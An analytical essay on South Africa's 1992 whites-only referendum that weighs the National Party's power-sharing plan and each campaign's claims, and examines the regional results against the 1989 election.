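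Parliament would have two houses, and both would have to pass every law. Parties would hold seats in the First House in proportion to their national vote. In the smaller Second House, each region would have the same number of seats, divided equally among all parties with enough support there. The NP suggested nine existing development regions as a starting point. The Second House would pass ordinary laws by simple majority but need a larger, "weighted" majority for constitutional amendments and for laws affecting minorities or regions.

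A collective Presidency made up of the leaders of the three largest parties would replace the State President. If those parties together did not represent a majority of voters, the leaders of other parties would join them. The chair could rotate every year, as in Switzerland. The Presidency would decide by consensus and appoint a cabinet drawn from several parties.

The table shows how this would work if three parties won 70, 18 and 12 percent of the vote in every region, and if 12 percent were enough to qualify for the Second House. The NP's plan did not set the threshold, though Green Left's *De Klerk's plan to entrench white privilege* gives it as 10 percent.

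| Share of the vote | Seats in the First House | Seats in the Second House | Places in the Presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 70% | one third | 1 of 3 |
| 18% | about 18% | one third | 1 of 3 |
| 12% | about 12% | one third | 1 of 3 |

The largest party could pass a bill through the First House alone, but in the Second House it would need the support of a party it had beaten by at least 52 percentage points. In the Presidency it would need the agreement of both other parties, because any of the three leaders could block a decision. Parliament could dismiss the Presidency as a whole, but the same leaders would presumably qualify to return until an election changed the size of their parties.

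The ANC called this "an attempt to disguise an effective minority veto". It accepted constitutional checks and a bill of rights, but objected that the NP wanted to make coalitions compulsory, when parties elsewhere form them voluntarily, and to let the losers paralyse the winner. De Klerk replied that his plan contained "no trickery or secret agenda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Vote Plan Gives Whites Veto*, and offered "a vote for all, but not the right to dominate or oppress".

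The ANC was right about the veto, as the arithmetic shows. Its charge of "disguise" is harder to support, because the NP openly proposed special majorities for laws that affected minorities. The NP did, however, avoid defining those minorities by race. Any party with enough votes would benefit, including Inkatha, and the NP said it was looking for a fairer basis than colour for defining political groups. In practice, whites were the group most likely to need the protection, and the party most of them supported had designed it.

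The local government proposals are stronger evidence for the ANC's suspicion. Accounts differ on the details, but all describe extra voting power for people who owned property or paid taxes. Green Left reported that a property owner's vote would count twice. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Opening Volley in a Difficult Negotiation* described a plan in which only owners, renters and taxpayers would elect half of each city council, shutting out millions of black squatters, farm workers and live-in servants. Laws had long restricted black ownership of land, so this rule would have carried the effects of apartheid into the new councils without mentioning race.

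It is uncertain how firmly the NP held to the plan. In his foreword, de Klerk called it "by no means a final constitution" but warned that nobody should expect the party to move away from it easily. Green Left reported that during the referendum campaign he called the proposals the NP's "bottom line". Green Left was hostile to him, but its report is consistent with his statement of 24 February that any binding agreements would rest on power-sharing.

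### What a Yes voter could have believed

White voters who followed the news could not reasonably have thought they were voting to keep black South Africans off the electoral roll, because the NP had accepted universal franchise in its plan and again at CODESA. In Eureka Street's *Voting yes to black and gay rights*, a journalist who voted as a young woman recalls helping to decide whether "a marginalised group of people should have the same rights as me". She may remember the question as simpler than it was, but she describes its main consequence accurately.

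A voter could reasonably have expected some form of guaranteed power-sharing, because de Klerk had promised to negotiate for it, but she had less reason to be certain of getting it. De Klerk listed the protection of minorities among the unresolved issues. On the day he announced the question, the ANC proposed that an assembly elected by all adults should write the constitution by a two-thirds majority, which would have allowed a party with two-thirds of the seats to write it alone. Newspapers carried this proposal three weeks before the vote, but a voter who relied on de Klerk's speeches might have missed its significance.

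After the vote, each side interpreted the result in its own favour. De Klerk told parliament in April that whites had given a "clear verdict" on the principles of the new constitution, including power-sharing without domination and the protection of minority rights. The ANC said the result was not an endorsement of the NP's policies but "a 'yes' vote for democracy". The newspaper New Nation went further and called it a "blank cheque", which de Klerk had told his audiences he was not asking for.

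What de Klerk told voters supports his reading, but the question on the ballot supports the ANC's. De Klerk chose the wording, and he could have asked for a mandate limited to power-sharing. Instead, he asked for permission to continue negotiating and left himself to decide whether the negotiated result was close enough to his promises.

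## What did the two campaigns tell white voters, and how well founded was it?

The ballot question did not specify the consequences of either answer, so the two campaigns spent three weeks warning voters about them. The Yes side warned that a No would bring back sanctions, end international sport, start a war and let the far right into power. The No side warned that a Yes would hand the country to communists, deprive white people of their farms and jobs, and put a black majority in charge. The Yes side had good evidence for most of its warnings, but its advertisements exaggerated how quickly and certainly disaster would come. The No side correctly predicted that a black majority would govern, but most of its predictions about what that government would do were wrong.

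### An unequal contest

The Yes side heavily outspent the No side in what the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa's White Voters Face Daunting Choice* (1992) called the most expensive advertising campaigns in the country's history. Business leaders set up a Private Sector Referendum Fund, which raised about R1 million according to South African History Online. The Los Angeles Times put business funding at $1 million, nearly three times as much at the exchange rate of the time. Either the newspaper confused the currencies or it counted company spending outside the fund. The money bought full-page advertisements in the country's dozen or so daily newspapers, most of which gave the Yes side a discount. The CP got no discount and had no comparable funds.

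The CP relied on several hundred town meetings, posters, and flyers that supporters delivered door to door. One poster played on President de Klerk's surname to suggest he had become Mandela's "klerk". De Klerk gave 85 speeches in three weeks.

The government controlled television. The national network showed a debate on the referendum almost every night, so viewers heard the case for No, but de Klerk also used the network to make his closing appeal in a long interview two days before the vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Ballot Calculus*, written before the first election open to all races, still listed control of state television and the support of most newspapers among the NP's strengths.

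Anglo American, Barlow Rand, BP, Caltex, First National Bank, Murray & Roberts, Shell and Standard Bank also canvassed their staff for a Yes vote, and at least one multinational hinted that it might leave the country if No won. *S. Africa's Landslide Vote Boosts De Klerk's Hand In Talks on Powersharing*, in The Christian Science Monitor, paraphrases Treurnicht as blaming his defeat partly on "intimidation by employers". The ballot was secret, so no company could punish an employee for voting No. But an employer who talks about closing a plant is also the one who would decide to close it, so the canvassing put pressure on workers even if the forecast was sincere.

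The CP made its position worse by spending the first days of the short campaign quarrelling over the proposed boycott. The moderates opposed a boycott because it would push the party to the margins while others negotiated the country's future. Some also believed they could win, because most of them represented rural districts where nearly everyone they met opposed de Klerk.

After deciding to take part, the CP joined forces with the AWB and the HNP. The three parties' leaders shared a platform in Church Square, Pretoria, at what was meant to be the city's main No rally, but The Christian Science Monitor reported a crowd of fewer than 4,000. The pact united the right and brought in the AWB's leader, Eugene Terre'Blanche, a much more exciting speaker than the CP's leader, Treurnicht. It also gave the Yes campaign photographs of Treurnicht beside men in khaki uniforms with swastika-like badges.

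P. W. Botha, de Klerk's predecessor, called for a No vote. According to the Monitor, he argued that CODESA had become a forum for the "phased capitulation of whites". De Klerk attributed Botha's stance to personal resentment. The endorsement was awkward for both sides, since Botha's own reforms had driven Treurnicht out of the NP.

### Jobs, debt and sanctions

Annette Strauss collected speeches and press statements from both sides in *The 1992 Referendum in South Africa*, and Kaufman analysed the Yes advertisements in two Afrikaans newspapers, *Die Volksblad* of Bloemfontein and *Die Burger* of Cape Town. The most common Yes message was economic. One advertisement read "Do not vote yourself out of a job". Another predicted that coal would lie in heaps, that grapes and apples would "rot in storage houses", and that even the smallest No majority would bring full sanctions "Immediately". A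 version in *Die Burger* focused on the Cape fruit industry, whose growers depended on exports.

As Green Left pointed out, the NP was admitting that sanctions had hurt, which its ministers had denied for years. The worst damage came from foreign banks, which had stopped renewing South African loans in 1985. De Klerk later wrote that the country was repaying about $1 billion a year. That was less than one percent of output, but South Africa had to earn it in foreign currency by exporting more than it imported. Whenever the economy grew, imports rose and used up the money needed for repayments, so the government had to hold growth back. Barend du Plessis, the finance minister at the time, told Kaufman that repaying old loans without receiving new ones had made strong growth impossible. By March 1992 the country was in the third year of a recession, and output fell by about two percent that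 year.

A second kind of advertisement claimed that de Klerk had already solved the problem. One in the *Sunday Times* of 8 March said that "sanctions have been lifted" and "investment capital is pouring in", and that a No vote would destroy all this overnight. The claim about sanctions was partly true. The European Community had ended its ban on new investment in December 1990, and President George Bush had lifted the main American trade and investment sanctions in July 1991. But the 1977 United Nations arms embargo, the European Community's oil embargo and the measures of many American states and cities were still in force. On 12 March the European Parliament said that a Yes vote would hasten the end of the arms sanctions. South Africa had also not regained normal access to international loans.

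The advertisement's claim of an investment boom was false. The week before the vote, the rand fell to its lowest level in two years, trading on the stock exchange had almost stopped, and firms were putting off new investments until they knew the result. Home buyers were adding clauses to their contracts that cancelled the sale if No won. But these facts support the advertisement's warning about a No vote, because people with money at stake expected it to cost them a great deal. Share prices and trading in the rand picked up as soon as the result was known.

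Would sanctions have returned? Several warnings came from abroad, though not all from people who could carry them out. South African History Online lists the following:

| Who gave the warning | What they said | Could they act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chester Crocker, former American assistant secretary of state for Africa | The United States would not defend a right-wing government and would demand punitive action | No, he had left office |
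| Federation of Economic Organisations, Japan | It would shun South Africa if the CP won | Partly, through its member companies |
| Australian government | It would reinstate sanctions and bar the national rugby team | Yes |
| Frontline States, the neighbouring countries opposed to apartheid | A summit in Lusaka issued a joint statement on what a No would mean for the region | Yes, but they had little economic weight |

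The CP replied that a No would not renew sanctions but would only slow reform and give white voters a new parliamentary election. This was the No side's best argument, and the Los Angeles Times found that it was winning over some moderates. It was partly right. De Klerk had promised to resign and call an election, so a CP government would have taken office weeks later at the earliest, and foreign parliaments needed time to pass new laws. The claim that sanctions would return "immediately" was therefore exaggerated where governments were concerned.

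Banks and companies, however, could refuse a loan or cancel a factory the morning after the vote without any new law, and the refusal of loans was already doing the most harm. The CP would also have had to persuade foreign governments that it was merely slowing reform while some of its officials were promising to bring back racial restrictions on where black people could live and travel. Sanctions would probably have returned in some form, though nobody can say how severe they would have been.

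The Yes campaign was less reliable about the benefits it promised, which included "More work for everyone". A Yes vote did help. The European Community ended its oil embargo in April 1992, and the economy grew again from 1993. But the Los Angeles Times' *Landslide White Vote Backs End to Apartheid* reported that Mandela would keep supporting economic sanctions until an interim government was in place. The Australian prime minister's statement on the result (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 1992) also made a review of the "remaining sanctions" depend on further progress at CODESA. Unemployment kept rising for years after the transition.

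### Cricket and rugby

The Yes campaign pointed to South Africa's return to international sport, which voters could watch on television. The country's cricketers were playing in their first World Cup, in Australia and New Zealand, after most countries had refused to play them for two decades. They reached the semi-finals two days before the vote, and the whole team voted Yes by absentee ballot. One advertisement asked readers whether they were happy that South African teams could compete in the Cricket World Cup, asked a similar question about rugby, and ended by asking how they could ever have thought of voting No.

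The claim that a No vote would renew South Africa's sporting isolation was well founded. Sporting bodies had readmitted the country because of the reforms, and the Australian government had said what it would do to the rugby team if No won. On polling day, most callers to a Johannesburg radio programme said the cricketers should withdraw from their tournament in that case. "We can't have it both ways," one said. The CP had no good answer, because other countries were unlikely to overlook a return to segregation. After the Yes vote, South Africa hosted and won the 1995 Rugby World Cup.

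### War if the talks ended

De Klerk told voters that a No would be "suicidal" and would isolate whites. In a television interview, he doubted South Africa would ever hold another constitutional election if voters rejected his reforms. Advertisements for a Yes vote asked readers whether they believed in "peaceful negotiations instead of bloody revolution", and whether they were glad nobody was planting bombs in shopping centres any more.

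Black leaders said much the same. If whites voted No, Mandela warned, "then there would be a fight". Chris Hani, the Communist Party leader and a former commander of the ANC's armed wing, threatened a return to mass violence and to making the country ungovernable. Frank Chikane, the general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, called a No vote "too ghastly to contemplate" because it would strengthen the case for a violent solution. Forecasts of violence were hard to separate from threats, because Mandela and Hani led people who would do some of the fighting.

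There were reasons to take them seriously. In a survey that Kaufman analysed, 57 percent of black respondents said they would advise a friend or relative to join Umkhonto we Sizwe. The uprising of 1985 and 1986 had killed between 2,000 and 3,000 people. Ending the talks would also have removed the ANC's reason for suspending its armed action.

But the ANC could not have won a war. The government had crushed the earlier uprising with a state of emergency, which halved the death rate within a year. In January 1990 the ANC's acting leader, Alfred Nzo, admitted that it lacked the capacity to intensify the armed struggle "in any meaningful way". By 1992 it had also lost its bases in neighbouring countries and its Soviet backing. A No vote would therefore probably have led to another round of strikes, riots, bombings and emergency rule. That would have been grim, but "revolution" suggested that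 white rule was about to fall by force.

Events later that year offer a partial test. CODESA stalled in May, and the ANC suspended its part in the talks after attackers killed 42 residents of the township of Boipatong in June. Human Rights Watch recorded fears that political violence would become uncontrollable, but no general war followed and the parties resumed negotiations. The test is only partial because both sides still wanted an agreement, whereas a CP government would have come to power by opposing one.

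The advertisements also left out the violence that was already happening. More than 225 black people were killed during the three weeks of the campaign, and right-wingers bombed NP offices. The bombings that had stopped were the ones that had frightened white shoppers. De Klerk said that rival black groups were behind the killings and that the cause would disappear within months, once black people saw their leaders shaking hands on a new constitution. But the fighting subsided only around 1995, about a year after Mandela became president, and Kaufman attributes this to a partial ANC victory over Inkatha rather than to the agreement.

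### The AWB as the alternative

The harshest Yes advertisements were about the far right. One showed a swastika next to the three-armed badge of the AWB. It said the swastika had "cost 45 million lives and six years of war" and asked how many lives the AWB's badge would cost. An NP poster showed an armed AWB man with the words "You can stop this man!"

This was an unfair picture of who would govern. If No had won, the next government would have been Treurnicht's. His party, the CP, rejected violence as a policy, though Treurnicht committed himself to constitutional methods only as long as they remained open. In February 1992, 38 percent of white respondents felt close to the CP and 12 percent to the AWB, and fewer than 3 percent would have advised a friend or relative to join the AWB. The AWB was so small that comparing it to the Nazi state was absurd.

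The advertisement was right that the CP and the AWB were linked and that some of their members were dangerous. The CP had chosen to ally itself with the AWB, and most white men had received military training as conscripts, so even a small movement could do serious harm. In April 1993 a CP supporter murdered Hani at the urging of Clive Derby-Lewis, a prominent CP politician. In March 1994 armed AWB men drove into the homeland of Bophuthatswana to prop up its ruler against a revolt. The raid collapsed, and television cameras filmed the killing of three of them. But both events happened after a Yes vote, and to that extent they count against the advertisement. Voting Yes kept the AWB out of government, but it did not stop armed extremists and may have made them angrier.

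The Yes campaign made a simpler and stronger point when it said the CP offered "a blank policy". The Monitor found party officials contradicting each other in public, so voters could not know what the party would do in office. Some officials promised not to return to apartheid, while others promised to bring back laws on residential segregation and the movement of black people. Koos van der Merwe, the leading moderate, suggested that the party drop its plan for a separate Coloured homeland and absorb three million Coloured people into the Afrikaners.

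### Communism and the farms

The No campaign saw a communist takeover as the main danger. Treurnicht predicted "massive chaos and total economic collapse", and said the communists would nationalise assets and suppress cultural groups. Terre'Blanche told the Pretoria rally that the vote was "a referendum between God and the communists". A CP advertisement pointed out that communist countries in Africa were among the poorest in the world. At least one black church leader agreed with the No campaign. Two days before the vote, Bishop Isaac Mokoena, who headed an association of independent churches, said the CP had to win to stop the ANC and the Communist Party.

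These fears had some basis in fact. The Communist Party was the ANC's formal ally, and the two organisations shared many leaders. The Freedom Charter, still the ANC's programme, promised to transfer mines, banks and monopoly industries to "the people as a whole" and to divide the land among those who worked it. White South Africans had also watched most of the settlers in Angola and Mozambique flee when Marxist movements took power there in 1975.

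Above all, the NP had made the same argument to voters for decades. In 1981 Botha described the struggle in South Africa as between Christian civilisation and communism. Louis le Grange, the minister whose death later left the Potchefstroom seat vacant, privately told cabinet colleagues that bloodshed brought voters back to the party. The NP had since dropped the argument, but the CP kept using it.

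The Communist Party's newspaper, Umsebenzi (1992), rejected the referendum as racist but asked white comrades to vote Yes, to defeat Treurnicht and stop de Klerk from claiming the whole majority for the National Party. This did not help de Klerk, because Conservative Party speakers could truthfully say that the communists wanted a Yes.

Voters in 1992 also had evidence against the No campaign's warnings. The Soviet Union no longer existed, so it could not finance a communist South Africa. Angola and Mozambique were poor partly because South Africa had spent years arming rebels in both countries. The best comparison was Namibia, which South Africa had ruled until 1990. A liberation movement with Soviet backing had won the election there, and white farmers had kept their land. Kaufman found that this settlement gave NP ministers confidence that such movements would honour an agreement.

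The prediction was wrong. Communists sat in the cabinet after 1994 as members of the ANC, but the government did not nationalise the mines or banks, and the economy grew.

The warning about farms was more specific. The CP said that the ANC would give white farms to the workers without compensation and redistribute a third of white people's assets. Land was Terre'Blanche's main theme in Pretoria, and the fear had spread beyond his followers. Abraham van Zyl, a farmer in the western Transvaal, was living on emergency food aid and had not decided how to vote. He told the Monitor that if black people took over the land "there will be no food for anyone".

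Mandela and other black leaders denied that they meant to seize white-owned farmland. An NP advertisement went further and told voters that "we already have an agreement" on a charter that would protect their property. This was misleading because, although the parties had agreed on a bill of rights, de Klerk's own list of unsettled points included property rights.

The charter eventually protected property, and the 1996 constitution required the state to pay compensation when it expropriated land. Governments after 1994 mostly bought farms from willing sellers and fell far short of their target of transferring 30 percent of white-owned farmland. A law of January 2025, 33 years after the referendum, could lend some support to the CP's warning because it allows expropriation without payment in limited circumstances. But white farmers still own most of the privately held farmland, and no government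 has redistributed a third of white assets.

### Jobs in the civil service

The CP also told white civil servants that they would lose their jobs. The warning was shrewd because the state employed a large share of Afrikaners and the government had just announced cuts that would eliminate thousands of white teaching posts. Mandela replied that an ANC-led government would not lay off white civil servants and that those who left would keep their benefits. He also told his supporters that whites were "fellow South Africans and we want them to feel safe".

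Few whites were inclined to take his word for it. In July 1992 only about 15 percent of them thought he was sincere about building a non-racial democracy, compared with 69 percent who thought de Klerk was. But he kept his word. In early 1993 the ANC agreed to what became known as the sunset clause, which protected the jobs and pensions of serving officials through the transition. After 1994 the state favoured black applicants for new posts and promotions, and it paid many white officials to leave early. The CP was wrong about mass dismissals, but white school-leavers did have less chance of a secure government career than their parents had.

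### Black majority government

The No campaign was most accurate about who would hold power. Willem Botha, a CP member of parliament, told a meeting in Uitenhage that whites would "no longer control the defence force, the police force and all the government institutions". Within about two years that was true of the government as a whole.

The Yes campaign did not admit this. De Klerk kept promising guaranteed power-sharing, and he had a motive to do so, since 92 percent of white respondents in 1990 thought that a future under an "African majority government" would be bad. The settlement that followed was majority rule, with compulsory power-sharing that expired after five years. Treurnicht had given voters a more accurate idea than de Klerk of who would be governing the country in 2000.

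De Klerk could have answered that he was stating an aim and that nobody yet knew how the talks would end. The CP's prediction also depended on the NP's later decision to give up its demand for a permanent veto. But the CP had good reason to expect the NP to give way, because black voters would outnumber white voters by about five to one, and a government that has accepted universal suffrage has little leverage to insist that the winner share power permanently.

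The CP correctly predicted black majority government, but that was not necessarily a reason to vote No. The party treated such a government as self-evidently a disaster, and the claims it used to show why, about communism, farms and jobs, mostly proved wrong. For a white voter who thought that all adults should choose their government, the same prediction was a reason to vote Yes.

### A separate white state

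The CP's alternative was partition, with a sovereign white state beside several black ones. During the campaign, the No side increasingly spoke of a *volkstaat*, a homeland for the Afrikaner people.

The best case for a separate Afrikaner state rested on self-determination, not white superiority. Afrikaners had their own language, churches and history, and no other country to go to. As a small minority, they could never expect to govern themselves in a common state, however fairly it treated them as individuals. Other peoples claimed the right to their own state on the same grounds, and the Soviet Union had just broken up into fifteen countries. The NP had itself spent thirty years telling Zulus, Xhosas and Tswanas that each people should rule itself in its own territory, so the CP could ask why Afrikaners alone should be refused.

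A separate white state was impractical because whites were a minority in every province, and farms, mines and factories everywhere depended on black labour. A state large enough to include most white people would have had a black majority, which its government would have had to expel or rule without consent. If the state were made small enough to have a white majority, most white people would have lived outside it and had to leave their homes to move there. De Klerk's predecessors had used the full power of the state for decades to try to divide the country by race, and had failed. Zach de Beer, the DP leader, concluded that a CP government would simply "decide which part of South Africa is to be reserved exclusively for whites".

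The CP had not agreed on any borders by polling day. Its moderates had in mind a modest territory that they could get only by negotiating, but Treurnicht refused to negotiate at all. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the result he vowed never to join talks in which he would have to "beg for my freedom" from Mandela. The interim constitution of 1993 provided for a council to investigate a volkstaat, but no such state was ever created.

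## How did the vote divide, and had white opinion moved since 1989?

The Yes side won by more than two to one, with 1,924,186 votes (68.7 percent) to 875,619 for No. Another 5,142 ballots were blank or spoiled. Turnout was 85 percent of the 3.3 million registered white voters, up from 69.5 percent in 1989, and the Los Angeles Times called it unprecedented. The day after the count, the Christian Science Monitor printed slightly higher totals of 1,925,065 and 875,676 and put turnout at 86 percent, a figure South African History Online repeats. The regional results add up exactly to the lower totals.

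De Klerk celebrated the result on 18 March, his 56th birthday, and said that whites had "risen above themselves". The Monitor, however, concluded that people who had supported the NP or the DP in 1989 had voted Yes and those who had supported the CP had voted No. If so, very few voters had changed sides in two and a half years.

### The fifteen regions

For the referendum, the government grouped the 166 parliamentary divisions into fifteen regions. The table compares the Yes vote in each region with the 1989 "reform vote", the combined vote for the NP and DP in the same divisions. The last column was calculated from unrounded figures.

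| Region | Province | Yes | No | Yes share, 1992 | Reform vote, 1989 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durban | Natal | 204,371 | 35,975 | 85.0% | 89.9% | −4.9 |
| Cape Town | Cape | 355,527 | 63,325 | 84.9% | 91.1% | −6.2 |
| Johannesburg | Transvaal | 324,686 | 89,957 | 78.3% | 75.2% | +3.1 |
| East London | Cape | 66,675 | 18,498 | 78.3% | 86.9% | −8.7 |
| Pietermaritzburg | Natal | 66,500 | 21,023 | 76.0% | 78.1% | −2.1 |
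| Port Elizabeth | Cape | 87,216 | 29,909 | 74.5% | 75.9% | −1.5 |
| George | Cape | 40,075 | 21,211 | 65.4% | 65.8% | −0.4 |
| Germiston | Transvaal | 164,025 | 86,844 | 65.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |
| Beaufort West | Cape | 18,941 | 11,798 | 61.6% | 62.2% | −0.6 |
| Bloemfontein | Orange Free State | 58,066 | 41,017 | 58.6% | 56.7% | +1.9 |
| Pretoria | Transvaal | 287,720 | 213,825 | 57.4% | 53.9% | +3.4 |
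| Kimberley | Cape | 33,504 | 27,993 | 54.5% | 55.7% | −1.2 |
| Roodepoort | Transvaal | 124,737 | 113,145 | 52.4% | 52.2% | +0.2 |
| Kroonstad | Orange Free State | 54,531 | 51,279 | 51.5% | 50.5% | +1.1 |
| Pietersburg | Transvaal | 37,612 | 49,820 | 43.0% | 42.9% | +0.1 |
| **All regions** | | **1,924,186** | **875,619** | **68.7%** | **68.1%** | **+0.6** |

Yes won every region except Pietersburg, in the far north of the Transvaal. By province, its share was 83 percent in Natal, 78 in the Cape, 63 in the Transvaal and 55 in the Orange Free State. Both Free State regions voted Yes, which ended the CP moderates' hope of a No majority there. The CP lost in Kroonstad even though it held five of the region's seven parliamentary seats.

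The No vote was too widely spread to suggest a location for a homeland. Pietersburg, the only region where No won, supplied less than 6 percent of all No votes. Pretoria supplied nearly a quarter, although Yes won there. These percentages are for regions, each much larger than the city it was named after. The Pretoria region included the farming and mining towns of the eastern Transvaal, and the Cape Town region extended up the west coast to Walvis Bay.

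### Afrikaans and English speakers

South African History Online reports that 62 percent of Afrikaans speakers and 79 percent of English speakers voted Yes. It attributes these estimates to unnamed "analysts" and does not explain their method. Officials did not count ballots by language, and the law prohibited opinion polls during the campaign, so the analysts may have inferred the figures from the regional results.

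The Monitor counted 1.1 million English-speaking voters, a third of the electorate, which allows a rough check of the estimates. If everyone else spoke Afrikaans and both groups turned out equally, the estimates imply a national Yes vote of 67.7 percent, one point below the actual result. This close fit does not confirm the estimates, because other pairs fit at least as well. Support of 60 percent among Afrikaans speakers and 86 percent among English speakers would produce 68.7 percent, as would 65 and 76 percent.

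A much safer conclusion is that most Afrikaans speakers voted Yes. If they cast two-thirds of all votes, or about 1.87 million, and also cast every No vote, then 47 percent of them voted No and 53 percent voted Yes. Any No votes from English speakers would raise the Afrikaans Yes share above 53 percent.

The Monitor called high turnout among English speakers the decisive factor in the size of the victory. It gave no turnout figures by language, but regional figures partly support the claim. Valid votes rose by 51 percent in Johannesburg, 42 percent in Durban and 39 percent in Cape Town, but by only 7 percent in Kroonstad. City turnout had been low in 1989 (44 percent in Hillbrow, in central Johannesburg), while some rural divisions had already passed 80 percent. If each region had voted as it did in 1992 but cast its 1989 share of the national vote, the Yes vote would have been 67.7 percent.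 The extra city votes therefore added about one point to the Yes share, or two points to a lead of 37.

### Checking the 1989 comparison

The regional figures for 1989 add up to 1,475,667 votes for the NP and DP and 690,186 for the CP and HNP. These sums exceed the national totals by 4,519 and 4,639 votes, exactly the votes cast for each side in Fauresmith, the division that ended in a tie. The national totals evidently omit Fauresmith, and including it lowers the reform vote only from 68.2 to 68.1 percent.

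Changes to the voters' roll did not distort the comparison much either. The provincial figures in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1989) add up to 3.14 million white voters at the end of 1988, and the roll grew by about 5 percent before the referendum. Each province's share of the 1992 vote was within about half a percentage point of its share of the 1988 roll, so the electorate had not shifted noticeably between provinces. Most of the 634,000 additional valid votes came from higher turnout, since at the 1989 turnout rate the larger roll would have produced only about 123,000 more ballots.

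Uncontested seats matter more. The DP won Sandton and Yeoville, in the Johannesburg region, without opposition in 1989, so these liberal areas cast no votes that year but did vote in 1992. If they had together cast 25,000 votes in 1989, nine in ten for the NP or DP, the region's reform vote that year would have been about 76.5 percent instead of 75.2. That would account for more than a third of the apparent rise in Johannesburg.

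In another 31 divisions, voters could choose between the NP and DP but had no right-wing candidate. Fifteen of these were in the Cape Town region, five in Durban, and three each in East London and Port Elizabeth. CP supporters there could vote No in 1992, but in 1989 they could only vote for a reform party or stay at home, and either choice inflated the reform share.

The Conservative Party (CP) did not contest every division in 1989, which probably explains most of the apparent fall in support for reform in the coastal cities. In the nine Durban divisions where it stood, the CP won 15.6 percent of the vote, and in 1992 No won 15.0 percent across all fourteen. In the ten Cape Town divisions where it stood, the CP won 25 percent, and in 1992 No won 15 percent across the whole region. The apparent losses of five and six points are therefore weak evidence that liberal voters had turned against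 reform.

A fairer comparison uses the nine regions where the right contested every division in 1989: Pretoria, Roodepoort, Pietersburg, Bloemfontein, Kroonstad, Kimberley, George, Beaufort West and Pietermaritzburg. Together they cast 45 percent of the 1992 vote. Support for reform there rose 1.5 points, from 55.2 percent for reform parties in 1989 to 56.7 percent for Yes in 1992. Pretoria accounts for most of the gain. In all four Cape and Natal regions, the Yes vote was slightly lower than the 1989 reform vote.

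The national figure can also be adjusted, but only by guessing how many votes the right would have won in the 31 divisions it did not contest. In liberal divisions where the CP did stand, it won about 5 percent in Randburg, 8 percent in Umhlanga and 14 percent in Hillbrow. If the right had won a tenth of the vote in those 31 divisions, and Sandton and Yeoville had voted as assumed above, the national reform vote in 1989 would have been about 66.6 percent. On that estimate, support for reform rose about two points in the two and a half years before the referendum.

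White voters divided between the two camps almost exactly as they had in 1989, but the reform camp now stood for much more. In 1989 the NP had promised only vague reform, and by March 1992 it had legalised the ANC and accepted universal franchise. The count shows no sign of the large defection that Schlemmer had thought possible.

### Regional totals and individual voters

This evidence does not prove the Monitor's claim that individuals voted the same way twice. Large shifts in opposite directions can produce similar totals, and the 634,000 extra votes make such shifts harder to trace.

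If everyone who voted in 1989 voted again and stayed on the same side, the extra voters must have split 71 to 29 in favour of Yes. If instead a tenth of the NP's and DP's voters, about 148,000 people, switched to No and nobody moved the other way, 94 percent of the extra voters must have chosen Yes. The totals fit both explanations, but the first is more plausible because it does not need new voters to be almost unanimous. The real movements were more complicated, since some of the 1989 voters had died, emigrated or stayed at home.

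Regional totals are just as poor a guide to how each language group voted. Suppose 85 percent of a region's voters chose Yes, and 70 percent of its voters spoke English and the rest Afrikaans. If every Afrikaans speaker voted Yes, about 79 percent of English speakers did too. If only 62 percent of Afrikaans speakers voted Yes, about 95 percent of English speakers did. The analysts would have needed survey data, or an assumption about how each group voted across regions, to choose between these possibilities.

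### The shift that disappeared

After the by-elections, analysts had expected a much closer result. The three divisions that the NP lost, Ladybrand, Virginia and Potchefstroom, were in the Bloemfontein, Kroonstad and Roodepoort regions. In all three regions, Yes won at least as large a share of the vote as the reform parties had in 1989. If the whole Roodepoort region had swung as far as Potchefstroom did in February, Yes would have won about 41 percent there, but four weeks later it won 52 percent. Potchefstroom may still have voted No, since the regional total does not show how any single town voted.

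Sussman argues that in the by-elections, local and economic complaints hid a general liberalisation of white attitudes, and the plurality system exaggerated the CP's gains. Plurality voting explains how the NP could lose a seat by a few thousand votes and appear to be collapsing, but it does not explain Potchefstroom, where the CP won 56 percent of the vote. Low turnout does not explain that loss either, since the two parties together received 17,352 votes, about 1,600 more than in 1989. The CP gained 2,645 votes and the NP lost 1,078.

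Missing candidates also made some of the CP's gains look larger than they were. The CP had not stood in Maitland in 1989, so its baseline there was the 441 votes cast for an HNP candidate. Some people who voted CP in the by-election may have wanted to do so two years earlier.

The other difference was that enough protest votes in the referendum would have ended de Klerk's government. Voters in Potchefstroom could punish the government over teaching jobs and still have him as president the next day.

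So either many by-election voters had favoured negotiations all along and were complaining about something else, or they had turned against negotiations and the campaign won them back. The poll that found 58 percent of whites in favour of reform shortly before the campaign is some evidence for the second explanation, though undecided voters may have lowered that figure. Sussman concludes that at most 30 percent of whites supported the right. Its share in the referendum was 31.3 percent, slightly more than he allows and only slightly below its 1989 share.

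### Allegations of fraud

Right-wing groups accused the government of rigging the referendum, but they do not appear to have published any evidence. Some later accounts say Treurnicht made the accusation too, but the Monitor and the Los Angeles Times both reported his reaction to the result, and neither mentions fraud. According to the Monitor, he blamed media propaganda, foreign interference and employers who intimidated their staff. These were complaints about the campaign, and those about propaganda and employers had some basis.

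Macau Daily Times' *1992 South Africa votes for change*, which reprints a BBC retrospective, says that turnout exceeded 96 percent in some districts. This extraordinary figure could be genuine, since turnout in Fauresmith had already reached 87 percent in 1989 and the national rate rose by almost 16 points between the two votes. An inaccurate local voter roll could also produce it.

The size of the victory makes it unlikely that fraud changed the outcome. If No had won, officials would have had to turn at least 524,000 No votes into Yes votes, nearly one in five of all those cast. They would also have had to keep the results close to the 1989 pattern, with the largest differences mostly in regions where the CP had left many seats uncontested. The government had also let its candidate lose the Potchefstroom by-election four weeks earlier, which suggests it was not willing to rig votes.

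Smaller irregularities are harder to rule out. The regional results add up to the national total, but falsified results could do so too. Regional figures also gave outsiders little to compare with what party workers had seen in individual towns. A false count could have changed the winner in a close region such as Kroonstad, where Yes led by 3,252 votes, without threatening de Klerk's national majority of more than a million.

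## Why did most white voters say yes?

Most white people who voted Yes in March 1992 probably thought that a black majority government would be bad for them. They voted Yes because they expected de Klerk to negotiate something better, and because they feared that refusing to negotiate would be worse.

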